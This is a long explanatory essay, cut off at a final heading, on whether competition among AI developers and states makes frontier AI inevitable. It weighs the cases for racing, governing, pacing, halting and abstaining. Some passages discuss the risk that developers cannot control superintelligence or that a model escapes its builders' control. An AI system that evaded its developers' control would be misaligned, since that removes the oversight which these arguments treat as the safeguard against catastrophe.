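# Has competition already settled whether AI will be developed? The cases for governing it, slowing it and stopping it

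## The question and the main positions

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they compete with one another, as do the countries where they work. Many people conclude that this competition will produce ever more capable systems whatever anyone decides, and that the remaining task is to govern them through law, standards and accountability. Others accept that the competition is real but doubt that it makes this outcome inevitable. Some of them think developers could slow down or stop if they acted together. Others think a person, company or country should refuse to build the technology even if everyone else continues.

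### Who builds frontier AI, and how fast it improves

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, and by extension the few companies able to build them. In December 2026 those companies are chiefly Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), with Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also competing. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in November that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The group is small partly because developers need so much compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres) to train and run frontier models.

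One way to measure the speed of AI progress is by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can finish alone. In *When AI builds itself*, a paper from Anthropic's own institute, Favaro and Clark (2026) put this at about four minutes on software tasks for a Claude model of March 2024. The figure was an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that.

The pace has also picked up, at least at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the company's research and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarised this as roughly two years of progress in one. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting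 the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The redactions matter most for estimating how much of the speed-up AI caused, on which METR admitted substantial uncertainty. The evidence for the speed-up itself is benchmark scores, which also came from Anthropic.

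Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so that progress feeds on itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to its own improvement, while others keep it for a process with no people in it. In September Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its model research, under human supervision.

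Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. (Since 29 September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, under an executive order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers, and the people who want a ban on superintelligence, mean the narrower thing.)

### From the pause letter to calls for a slower pace

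The best-known early demand for restraint was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, said AI companies were in an "out-of-control race". They asked all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. The request was narrower than its reputation suggests, as the organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market. They also cited human cloning and the modification of heritable human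 genes as earlier cases in which society had held back.

No leading company paused. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, talked publicly about going slower but said they could not because of "geopolitical adversaries", according to the Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. By September, Amodei was calling for a slower pace anyway. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it.

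In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still holds that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. On this view, extra time has become worthwhile only now that researchers have something to study.

### The argument from competition

The belief that rivalry has already decided the matter rests on an argument that few people state in full. Spelled out, it has five steps:

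1. Highly capable AI gives large economic and military advantages to whoever has it.
2. Several rivals, both companies and states, can build it.
3. None of them can trust the others to hold back.
4. So someone will build it, whatever any one of them does.
5. So the task is to govern AI, and not to abstain from it.

Trump stated the first step as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, 2026). Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give a longer version in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They argue that because machines can in principle do any task, a country that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind the rest.

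They also have an argument for the second step that does not depend on who leads in 2026. Inventions tend to appear soon after their ingredients do, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same method of smelting aluminium. If AI is like aluminium, the absence of any one inventor would delay it very little.

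In support of the third step, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations at Deakin University, makes the same point about states in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He argues that Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was keeping it, and that Beijing would not stop while American firms were ahead. Amir adds that inspectors can examine a uranium enrichment plant but cannot inspect a model in the same way.

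Amir concludes that fear and competition have settled whether the race continues, and that the open question is how the parties run it.

The fourth step is plausible for each developer considered alone. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would presumably reach the same capabilities within months, judging by the gaps Amodei describes. OpenAI and Google can each say the same about their own departure, but each company's argument assumes that the other two would carry on. It doesn't show that AI would still be developed if all three held back at once, along with the Chinese developers, because the rivals who were going to build it anyway would have stopped too.

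Anthropic has more or less conceded that AI development is not unstoppable. In June 2026 it said it would support a temporary halt to frontier development if the other leading companies did the same and the parties could verify it, according to LB.ua's *Anthropic закликав скоординовано сповільнити розвиток ШІ через ризики його самовдосконалення* (2026). By its own account, the obstacle is the distrust in step 3, which inspection and agreements can sometimes reduce.

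Joint restraint might still be impossible. It would have to bind every developer near the frontier, along with newcomers who could catch up, and one defector might be enough to undo it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei made a similar argument in November. He wanted binding law in place of self-regulation because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. So a defender of step 4 can repair it by adding that the developers are unable to coordinate. That may be true, but it is a further claim about politics and inspection, and it needs evidence beyond the existence of competition.

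### Five things "settled" can mean

People who call the matter settled can have any of five things in mind:

- AI exists and will stay.
- Much more capable AI will come eventually.
- The time at which it comes is fixed.
- It is fixed who will build it.
- The conditions under which they build it are fixed.

Few people dispute that AI will remain in use. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls its wide use "already a fact", and even the organisers of the 2023 letter did not call for limits on existing products.

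Whether much more capable AI will eventually arrive is more contentious. Barnett and colleagues think that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilisation. This is technological determinism, the view that such constraints and competition, more than choice, decide which technologies appear and when. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable". Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to advance first. Favaro and Clark, researchers at Anthropic, are less fatalistic than Amodei about one part of this future, and write that AI able to design its successor entirely by itself is "not inevitable".

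Determinists such as Barnett and colleagues grant that governments may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. They deny only that governments can forgo it for good. Some of their opponents want such a delay. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on safety research.

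Much of the case for staying in the race assumes that who builds AI is still undecided. The fear that an authoritarian state will build it first makes sense only if someone else might. People who want to govern AI must also assume that the conditions under which it is developed are undecided, since otherwise there would be nothing for them to do.

Even if AI is here to stay and far more capable AI will come one day, step 5 does not follow. Both claims are compatible with a thirty-year ban on superintelligence, or with one company's decision to leave the field. To reach step 5, a person must also believe that the date cannot move by enough to matter, that refusing would only pass the work to someone no more careful, and that the conditions under which AI is built can still be changed. Competition must therefore be strong enough to fix when AI comes and to make any one builder's refusal pointless,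 but weak enough for rules to shape how the builders work. That may be the case, but a company that can't pause for six months without falling too far behind may not be able to spend six months on safety testing either.

Amir sees the difficulty and answers that governments should choose rules that benefit each party whatever its rivals do. Examples include requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force and setting up a direct line between major powers for when an automated system raises an alarm. Generals have their own reasons to want both. But both rules concern war, and neither would apply to a company training a model it could not control, which is the danger that most worries those who want to slow AI development.

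### The positions

People who want to build AI first accept the argument as far as step 4 and conclude that holding back is pointless. Barnett and colleagues think the only choice is between hastening full automation and waiting for others to bring it about. In addition to claiming that automation is inevitable, they argue that it would be a very good thing. Trump makes a national version of the argument, aimed at beating China.

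People who favor governing AI, including Amir, accept all five steps. They look for laws, standards and outside checks that can stay effective while development continues.

Pacing means coordinating to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, its best-known advocate, combines it with a good deal of regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

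Supporters of a halt want to stop development beyond a stated capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely, and strong public support for it. Some supporters want a treaty, because a ban in one country would leave others free to continue. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

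The last position is abstention, the refusal to build the technology whatever others do. It does not require step 4 to be false, because a person can believe that others will build it and still decline to help. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compared the resignation with Amodei's essay of the same month and found almost the same diagnosis in both. Amodei, however, would not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

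## The argument that AI will be built anyway, so build it first

The fullest case for building first is the October 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put up barriers by banning one technology or rushing another. Most of their evidence is historical, and much of it concerns technologies considerably more modest than AI.

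### Inventions that arrive on schedule

Each technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call the structure of these dependencies a "tech tree" and argue that people discover its shape but cannot choose it.

A tree of this kind limits the order of inventions but doesn't show that anyone will make them. To argue that someone will, Barnett and colleagues cite inventions that several people made independently. Besides aluminium smelting, these include the jet engine, which Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both had running by April 1937, and the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on 14 February 1876, the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical device. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that such multiple discoveries are the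 normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Barnett and colleagues think AI models are likewise built soon after they become possible. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Bell, the world would have had Gray's telephone. But this evidence is much weaker support for conclusions about what happens when all the capable inventors hold back together, because nobody was trying to stop Bell, Gray, Whittle or von Ohain. The sample is also skewed because it leaves out devices that people could have built but didn't, since those left no patent filings to count.

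Barnett and colleagues then compare the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Both irrigated their fields, laid out cities on grids around central plazas, used the concept of zero and traded with currency. Both had kings, hereditary nobles and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so different societies end up with the same solutions.

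Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed for themselves. Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, and ran no carts on them. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto their backs. He adds that Greeks of the second century BC made a geared device for tracking the heavens, and that nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

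These cases count against the claim that humanity develops "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". A determinist can point out that Mexico City is full of cars today, but if the theory allows a delay of any length, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. The way the wheel finally came into use is also a problem for Drago, though, because Spaniards brought it, along with horses, steel and a new government. Mesoamerica could do without carts while it was isolated, but it could not choose to stay isolated.

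### Why bans are supposed to fail

The essay's discussion of deliberate restraint matters most for AI. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but think this was easy because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce energy at a similar price. They expect bans to fail where a technology does something nothing else can do, and where it gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.

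They offer several examples. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but couldn't contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the authorities built-in access. That effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Nuclear weapons also spread despite international efforts to stop them. They discount the apparent exception of human cloning because it would take decades or longer to give any country an edge.

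On this account, AI is about as hard to ban as a technology can be, since it could raise output in nearly every kind of work, and tools that merely assist people could not serve as a lasting substitute. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Drago complains that the essay's claim narrows. At first, the claim is that inventions follow almost spontaneously once their ingredients exist, but later this is inevitable only for technologies that give a decisive advantage. He also calls the position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say a technology wasn't decisive whether people deliberately brought it forward or could have developed it and didn't.

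That second charge against the essay is fair, but the rule could still be true. One could test it by collecting technologies that generals or investors expected to be decisive at the time, then counting how many of them governments suppressed. Barnett and colleagues instead choose their examples knowing how each one turned out. AI also fits the rule fairly easily, because a country whose machines could do most of its work would plainly gain a large advantage.

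Drago's better argument is that people can sometimes create a substitute that doesn't yet exist. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a tolerable price. Governments and investors then paid for wind and solar power until both could compete. Drago wants the same approach to AI, to produce tools that make workers more productive, models that individuals control, and powerful systems confined to one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones is called differential technological development.

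Allan Dafoe, a director of safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has spent much of his career on technological determinism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he called differential development very important but gave reasons to doubt that it is feasible. Someone has to find two workable paths and foresee where each leads, which is very hard. Anyone who can reliably spot the next workable technology could make a fortune. Dafoe also suspects that people overstate how much sooner wind and solar could have succeeded.

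Drago's alternative has become less viable since he proposed it in 2025. He could argue then that AI agents were still unreliable and that customers valued assistance more than automation. Models can now do long software tasks alone, so a company selling tools for human workers has to compete with agents that can often do the work themselves.

### Two theories behind the argument

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) states the long-run claim in its most general form, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that as long as research and development continue, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability that technology can provide. The claim is about capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular devices. Bostrom reasons that a neglected capability becomes easier to reach as general knowledge and instruments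 improve, until somebody either comes upon it indirectly or can reach it directly with a tiny effort.

Cheaper chips are a serious problem for anyone who wants a very long ban on superintelligence, because the enforcers would have to find and stop ever smaller projects. Dafoe similarly argues that once compute is cheap enough for any PhD student to experiment with, somebody will probably find the missing insight.

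Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would ever produce it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continues. A permanent halt to superintelligence would be an example of the second, so the conjecture is in effect a prediction that no such halt will last. It gives no dates, and would be just as true if superintelligence arrived in 2400. Bostrom also allows that the results may depend on the order in which technologies appear and on the laws and institutions in place when they do, and he notes that having a capability doesn't imply using it.

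The mechanism Dafoe proposes, military–economic competition, could work much faster. He developed the idea in a doctoral thesis and a 2015 article, partly in answer to scholars who said that technology merely opens a door. He agrees that it does, and adds that competition "forces us through".

The mechanism starts with a new technology that most groups are free to ignore. Once one group adopts it and gains an advantage in wealth or war, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, the societies that remain are the ones that took up effective technologies, whatever their members would have preferred. Dafoe argues that competition removes many of people's choices over centuries, even though a historian looking at a shorter period sees people making them.

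His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about two and a half centuries, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. (Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms.) In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to open the country to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and promised to return in a year with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques.

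The same example shows that the mechanism is weaker when geography protects a state. Japan is an island, and a state on the open steppe could not have gone its own way for nearly as long. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in modern times, though politicians still respond strongly to warnings that an adversary is getting ahead. Research summarised by PoliSciData found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more evenly among states and rivalry between them is stronger. Changes in the spread of power also came before the changes in adoption. The pressure to adopt therefore varies with circumstances, and it is probably high when the United States and China compete so broadly.

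The Japanese case differs from superintelligence, however, because Perry already had steamships and nobody has superintelligence yet. Dafoe's mechanism explains most clearly why others must follow once somebody has a technology. For now, the pressure comes from the expectation that somebody will build superintelligence. Dafoe accounts for this by arguing that societies anticipate defeat and adapt before it happens, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane. But unlike Japan, which faced an existing threat, a government that acts on what it expects its rivals to do can change course if it comes to expect something else.

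### What the money commits the companies to

Others think AI has become unstoppable because companies have promised so much money to it. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. About $1.3 trillion of that was for leases that had not yet begun, and $1.9 trillion was for other purchases. Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion, roughly eight times its figure a year earlier.

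Such totals depend on which companies and commitments one counts. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gave a lower figure in July. In August, Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $3 trillion for seven companies, including Nvidia, on top of some $770 billion in debt and lease obligations already on their balance sheets.

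Anthropic then sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Shareholders generally want growth, and the managers of a listed company have to answer to them. But investors bought the shares two months after Amodei had called for a slower pace, so either they could accept a slowdown or they didn't expect one.

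Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had invested $1.1 trillion since 2023, and analysts expected another $745 billion in 2026 alone. Some of this money cannot be recovered, but having paid for a data centre is no reason to train a more dangerous model in it. A board can also cut spending that is planned but not yet contracted at any time.

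Leases fall in between. The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026), using figures Reuters compiled, warned that if demand disappoints, the companies could be stuck with capacity that is "difficult to shed". Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and Oracle has warned that they may not match its customers' contracts. But Investor.bg's *Oracle оглавява вълната от наеми на центрове за данни* reported in December 2025 that certain leases let the tenant escape future obligations under some conditions.

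Not all of the $3 trillion is for AI data centres, either. Al Bayan notes that Alphabet and Amazon include content licences in their totals and that Meta includes some spending on consumer devices.

Much also depends on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. They account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies are waiting to fill, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla: AI platform reliability decreases as outages surge*. The leaders of both companies have backed a slower pace. If the two companies bought much less computing than they have promised to, because of an agreement or a shortage of cash, the rest of the industry would have to rethink its plans.

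Leases and orders commit companies to paying for buildings, chips and electricity, but not to reaching any particular level of capability. During a slowdown the same data centres could run existing models for paying customers, although the companies investing today probably expect customers to want much better ones. The commitments may have a greater effect on politics, because a company that owes decades of rent has a strong reason to lobby against any rule that might leave its buildings idle.

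### A belief that helps to make itself true

Companies sign thirty-year leases because they expect AI to be enormously valuable. The Next Web reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has compared the current spending to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, when the company invested for years before demand caught up. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of arguments about the future of technology by two political scientists at Georgetown University, examines where this kind of confidence comes from.

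In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that machines more intelligent than people would inevitably transform human life beyond recognition, an event known as a technological singularity. He admitted that nobody could predict how it would come about, but thought this unimportant. Ten years later he added what has since become a standard reason for thinking it inevitable, which is that people would do anything to be first because they had so much to gain.

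Fisher and Severini distinguish thinkers who regard such a transformation as certain from those, like Bostrom, who regard it as likely. They argue that certainty requires being sure that non-biological intelligence is possible, that people could recognise it, that long historical trends are a guide to the future, and that innovation will keep overcoming the obstacles to it. They doubt that anyone can settle these questions scientifically. They also criticise sceptics such as Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth always levels off. Modis fitted a curve to early figures on internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

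Their conclusion is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Companies and states that expect AGI feel they have to build it first, so they invest the money that brings it closer.

AI has improved a lot since they wrote in January 2025, and it is now much harder to doubt that machines can do demanding intellectual work. This doesn't affect their point about belief, which concerns why companies race and applies even if the technology works perfectly. But they don't measure how much belief drives the race. Some of the investment surely follows from products that people already pay for, and it would continue even if every executive stopped calling AI inevitable.

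Drago's account of how the boom began partly supports their view. Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. Most people there, he says, didn't think ChatGPT would succeed. In his view, these decisions brought general AI forward by decades. Dafoe's remarks suggest a smaller effect, because cheap compute would have led somebody else to the same discoveries before long. But the price and supply of compute also depend on how much people invest in it, so if compute determines when general AI arrives, the people who decide how many chips to buy have some influence over the timing.

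But a belief that all the competitors share can only lose its influence if several of them change their minds at about the same time or find a way to reassure one another.

### "Whoever wins super intelligence wins"

In the version national leaders usually give, a rival will build advanced AI, so their own side has to build it first. The Indian news agency IANS reported that at the White House on 29 September 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and predicted that there would probably be no second place. He was talking about AI in general, and the rival he had in mind was chiefly China. For Trump, being first doesn't rule out precautions. On the same day, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safeguards and outside audits.

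This version of the argument relies less on history than the Mechanize essay does. It can be right even if the wheel, the telephone and the Clipper Chip prove nothing, because a government can fear that a particular rival will build AI without believing that AI is inevitable. It also makes delay look risky, since the other side may gain any time that one side gives up. But it assumes that China would carry on if the United States slowed down, which is a factual question about China, and that whoever builds the system first will control it.

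Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt, reject that last assumption. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. Learning how to make such AI would normally take a lot of trial and error, they say, but with superintelligence there is no room for error. If they are right, it makes no difference which country wins, however good its intentions.

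How much this damages the case for racing depends on how likely developers are to lose control. If they can reliably control superintelligence, who has it first matters a great deal, and it is reasonable to fear a dictatorship getting it first. If they can't, racing brings the disaster sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that developers can't control it. Someone less sure might still want a careful country to lead, because it could use its lead to do safety research before taking the last dangerous steps.

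A country can use its lead only once, and Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is seldom more than a year. If American companies used that time for safety work, they would reach superintelligence at about the same time as their rivals, and if they used it to stay ahead, they would get there first without having done that work. A larger lead or an agreement that slowed both sides would ease this tradeoff.

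Dafoe's mechanism doesn't support the argument either. Competition favours technologies that make their users stronger, and an AI that its builders cannot control may not do that. But competition eliminates bad choices only after somebody has made them. A state that adopts a useless weapon may lose a war, and its neighbours can learn from the mistake, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building an uncontrollable AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

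### The missing case against delay

Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a transformative technology, which grants many of their opponents most of what they are asking for. The essay ends with a job advertisement inviting engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if the technology's arrival date can change. If more engineers can bring that date forward, then fewer engineers or less compute can presumably push it back.

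A restriction that eventually fails can still last long enough to be useful, and some of the failures in the essay would count as successes by that standard. American restrictions on encryption collapsed within five years, but Amodei sees great value in slowing AI by even a year or two. The comparison isn't exact, because those restrictions tried to stop the spread of something that already existed, whereas a slowdown in AI would have to hold back the companies inventing it.

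Even if AI is inevitable, delaying it might not be harmful, so Barnett and colleagues need a separate argument that it would be. They offer a short passage on the benefits of automating all work, including medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. If AI will cure diseases, some people will die because the cures came a year late. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a writer who calls himself a technological determinist, accepts this and mentions the lives that self-driving cars could save. But it also argues that how a change happens matters even when the change is inevitable. Its example is the British Empire, which it says was always going to end. Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. The faster full automation comes, the less time a society has to prepare for it.

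Barnett's own forecasts suggest a need to prepare. In an article earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, he guessed that there was about a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two-in-three chance within a hundred. Mechanize answers that government redistribution, investments and charity would support people who could no longer live on their wages. Drago thinks it reckless to rely on this, because governments that no longer need their citizens' labour will have less reason to look after them. Even if Mechanize is right, somebody has to design the taxes and payments and get them through a legislature before wages fall that far.

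## The argument for governing what is already being built

Many people accept that AI will be built but don't want it built as soon as possible. They think governments and companies should work on how developers train, test and release their models, because that can still change.

### Whether to build and how to build

The position depends on the view that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, which he recalls some people believing when he entered the field. In his view, whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer adds and how well it tests them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is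 happening inside it, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong.

If many developers are already at work, trying to stop them also takes time away from regulating them. Legislatures pass few laws on AI, and the months they spend on a ban that fails could have gone to rules on testing. Anthropic has long described its own existence in similar terms. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company called itself a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier.

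The drawbacks of trying to stop AI are easy to overstate, though, because much of the work would also help govern it. An agency that could count a company's chips, inspect its training runs and test its models would help enforce safety standards, and a government would need the same agency to halt development.

Amodei rejects both a halt and a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first concerns competition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If Amodei thinks it would still be bad, his case depends mostly on the belief that AI can be built safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing this, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei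 believes it or how the company would discover that it was wrong.

Amir's case depends more on whether a pause is feasible. In his Australian Institute of International Affairs article, he considers the strongest version of a pause, a conditional slowdown that applies only to the most capable systems and that the few developers able to build them can verify. He expects even this to fail. Within a year of the United States restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models over a vulnerability, and Anthropic replied that people could already reproduce the problem on rival systems.

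Neither example is as discouraging as Amir makes it sound. Export controls didn't stop China, as SMIC's chips show, but they may well have slowed it, and Amodei considers them a major reason for the American lead. The June episode shows that a rule for one company does little about its rivals, but also that a single government department had a good deal of leverage, because it could switch off a leading developer's best models.

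### Preparing for harm instead of preventing AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position without believing that superintelligence is near. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, arguing that these are hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and would leave society dependent on a few companies never making a mistake. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm from any source.

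One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email doesn't have the information to distinguish a criminal from a salesman. An email provider's filter has much more, about both the sender and the recipient, so it is a better place for the defence. The filter also works against criminals who use an unregulated model.

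This argument is strong when harms are small and frequent, because defenders can learn from each one, but weaker when the first harm could be enormous. Amodei notes that attackers may have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, where one successful attack could kill a great many people. But resilience can be combined with rules for developers. Anthropic (2026) proposed both in its *Advanced AI Framework*, half of which concerns public investments that would make a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out.

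Some of the most serious harms also come from customers who use AI as its makers intended. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Amir cites, warns that AI must not erode human dignity, above all in war and in decisions about human life. An army could violate that principle with a thoroughly tested model. Testing rules for developers therefore leave a gap that only limits on use can fill, such as Amir's proposed requirement that a person authorise any lethal force.

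### The race to the top

Amodei also thinks one careful company can lead others to improve before any law requires it, through what he calls a race to the top. When a company adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose that company because of it. Amodei asks them to explain why to the employers they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure, and rivals can copy any safety technique the company publishes.

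A leading company has more of this influence because more people want to work for it and buy from it. But Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and is drawing its competitors into both. That might be worthwhile if the best practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but he thinks they are still woefully inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's account, a company can exert some of this influence from second place, which weakens the reason for leading. He worries, to a lesser extent, that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, leading other employers to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

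In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz goes through an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin about whether Anthropic's conduct fits the theory. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up Anthropic's own research. Both lists can be accurate, since under the theory the company must be careful and also stay ahead, and staying ahead is expensive. Judging the bargain would require knowing how much faster the whole industry moves because Anthropic is in it, and the exchange can't settle that.

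At least one AI company has clearly imitated a rival's promise, though copying a promise is much easier than copying the practice. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Two months later, OpenAI delivered considerably less, as the evaluators' terms show.

### Rules on reports, tests and damages

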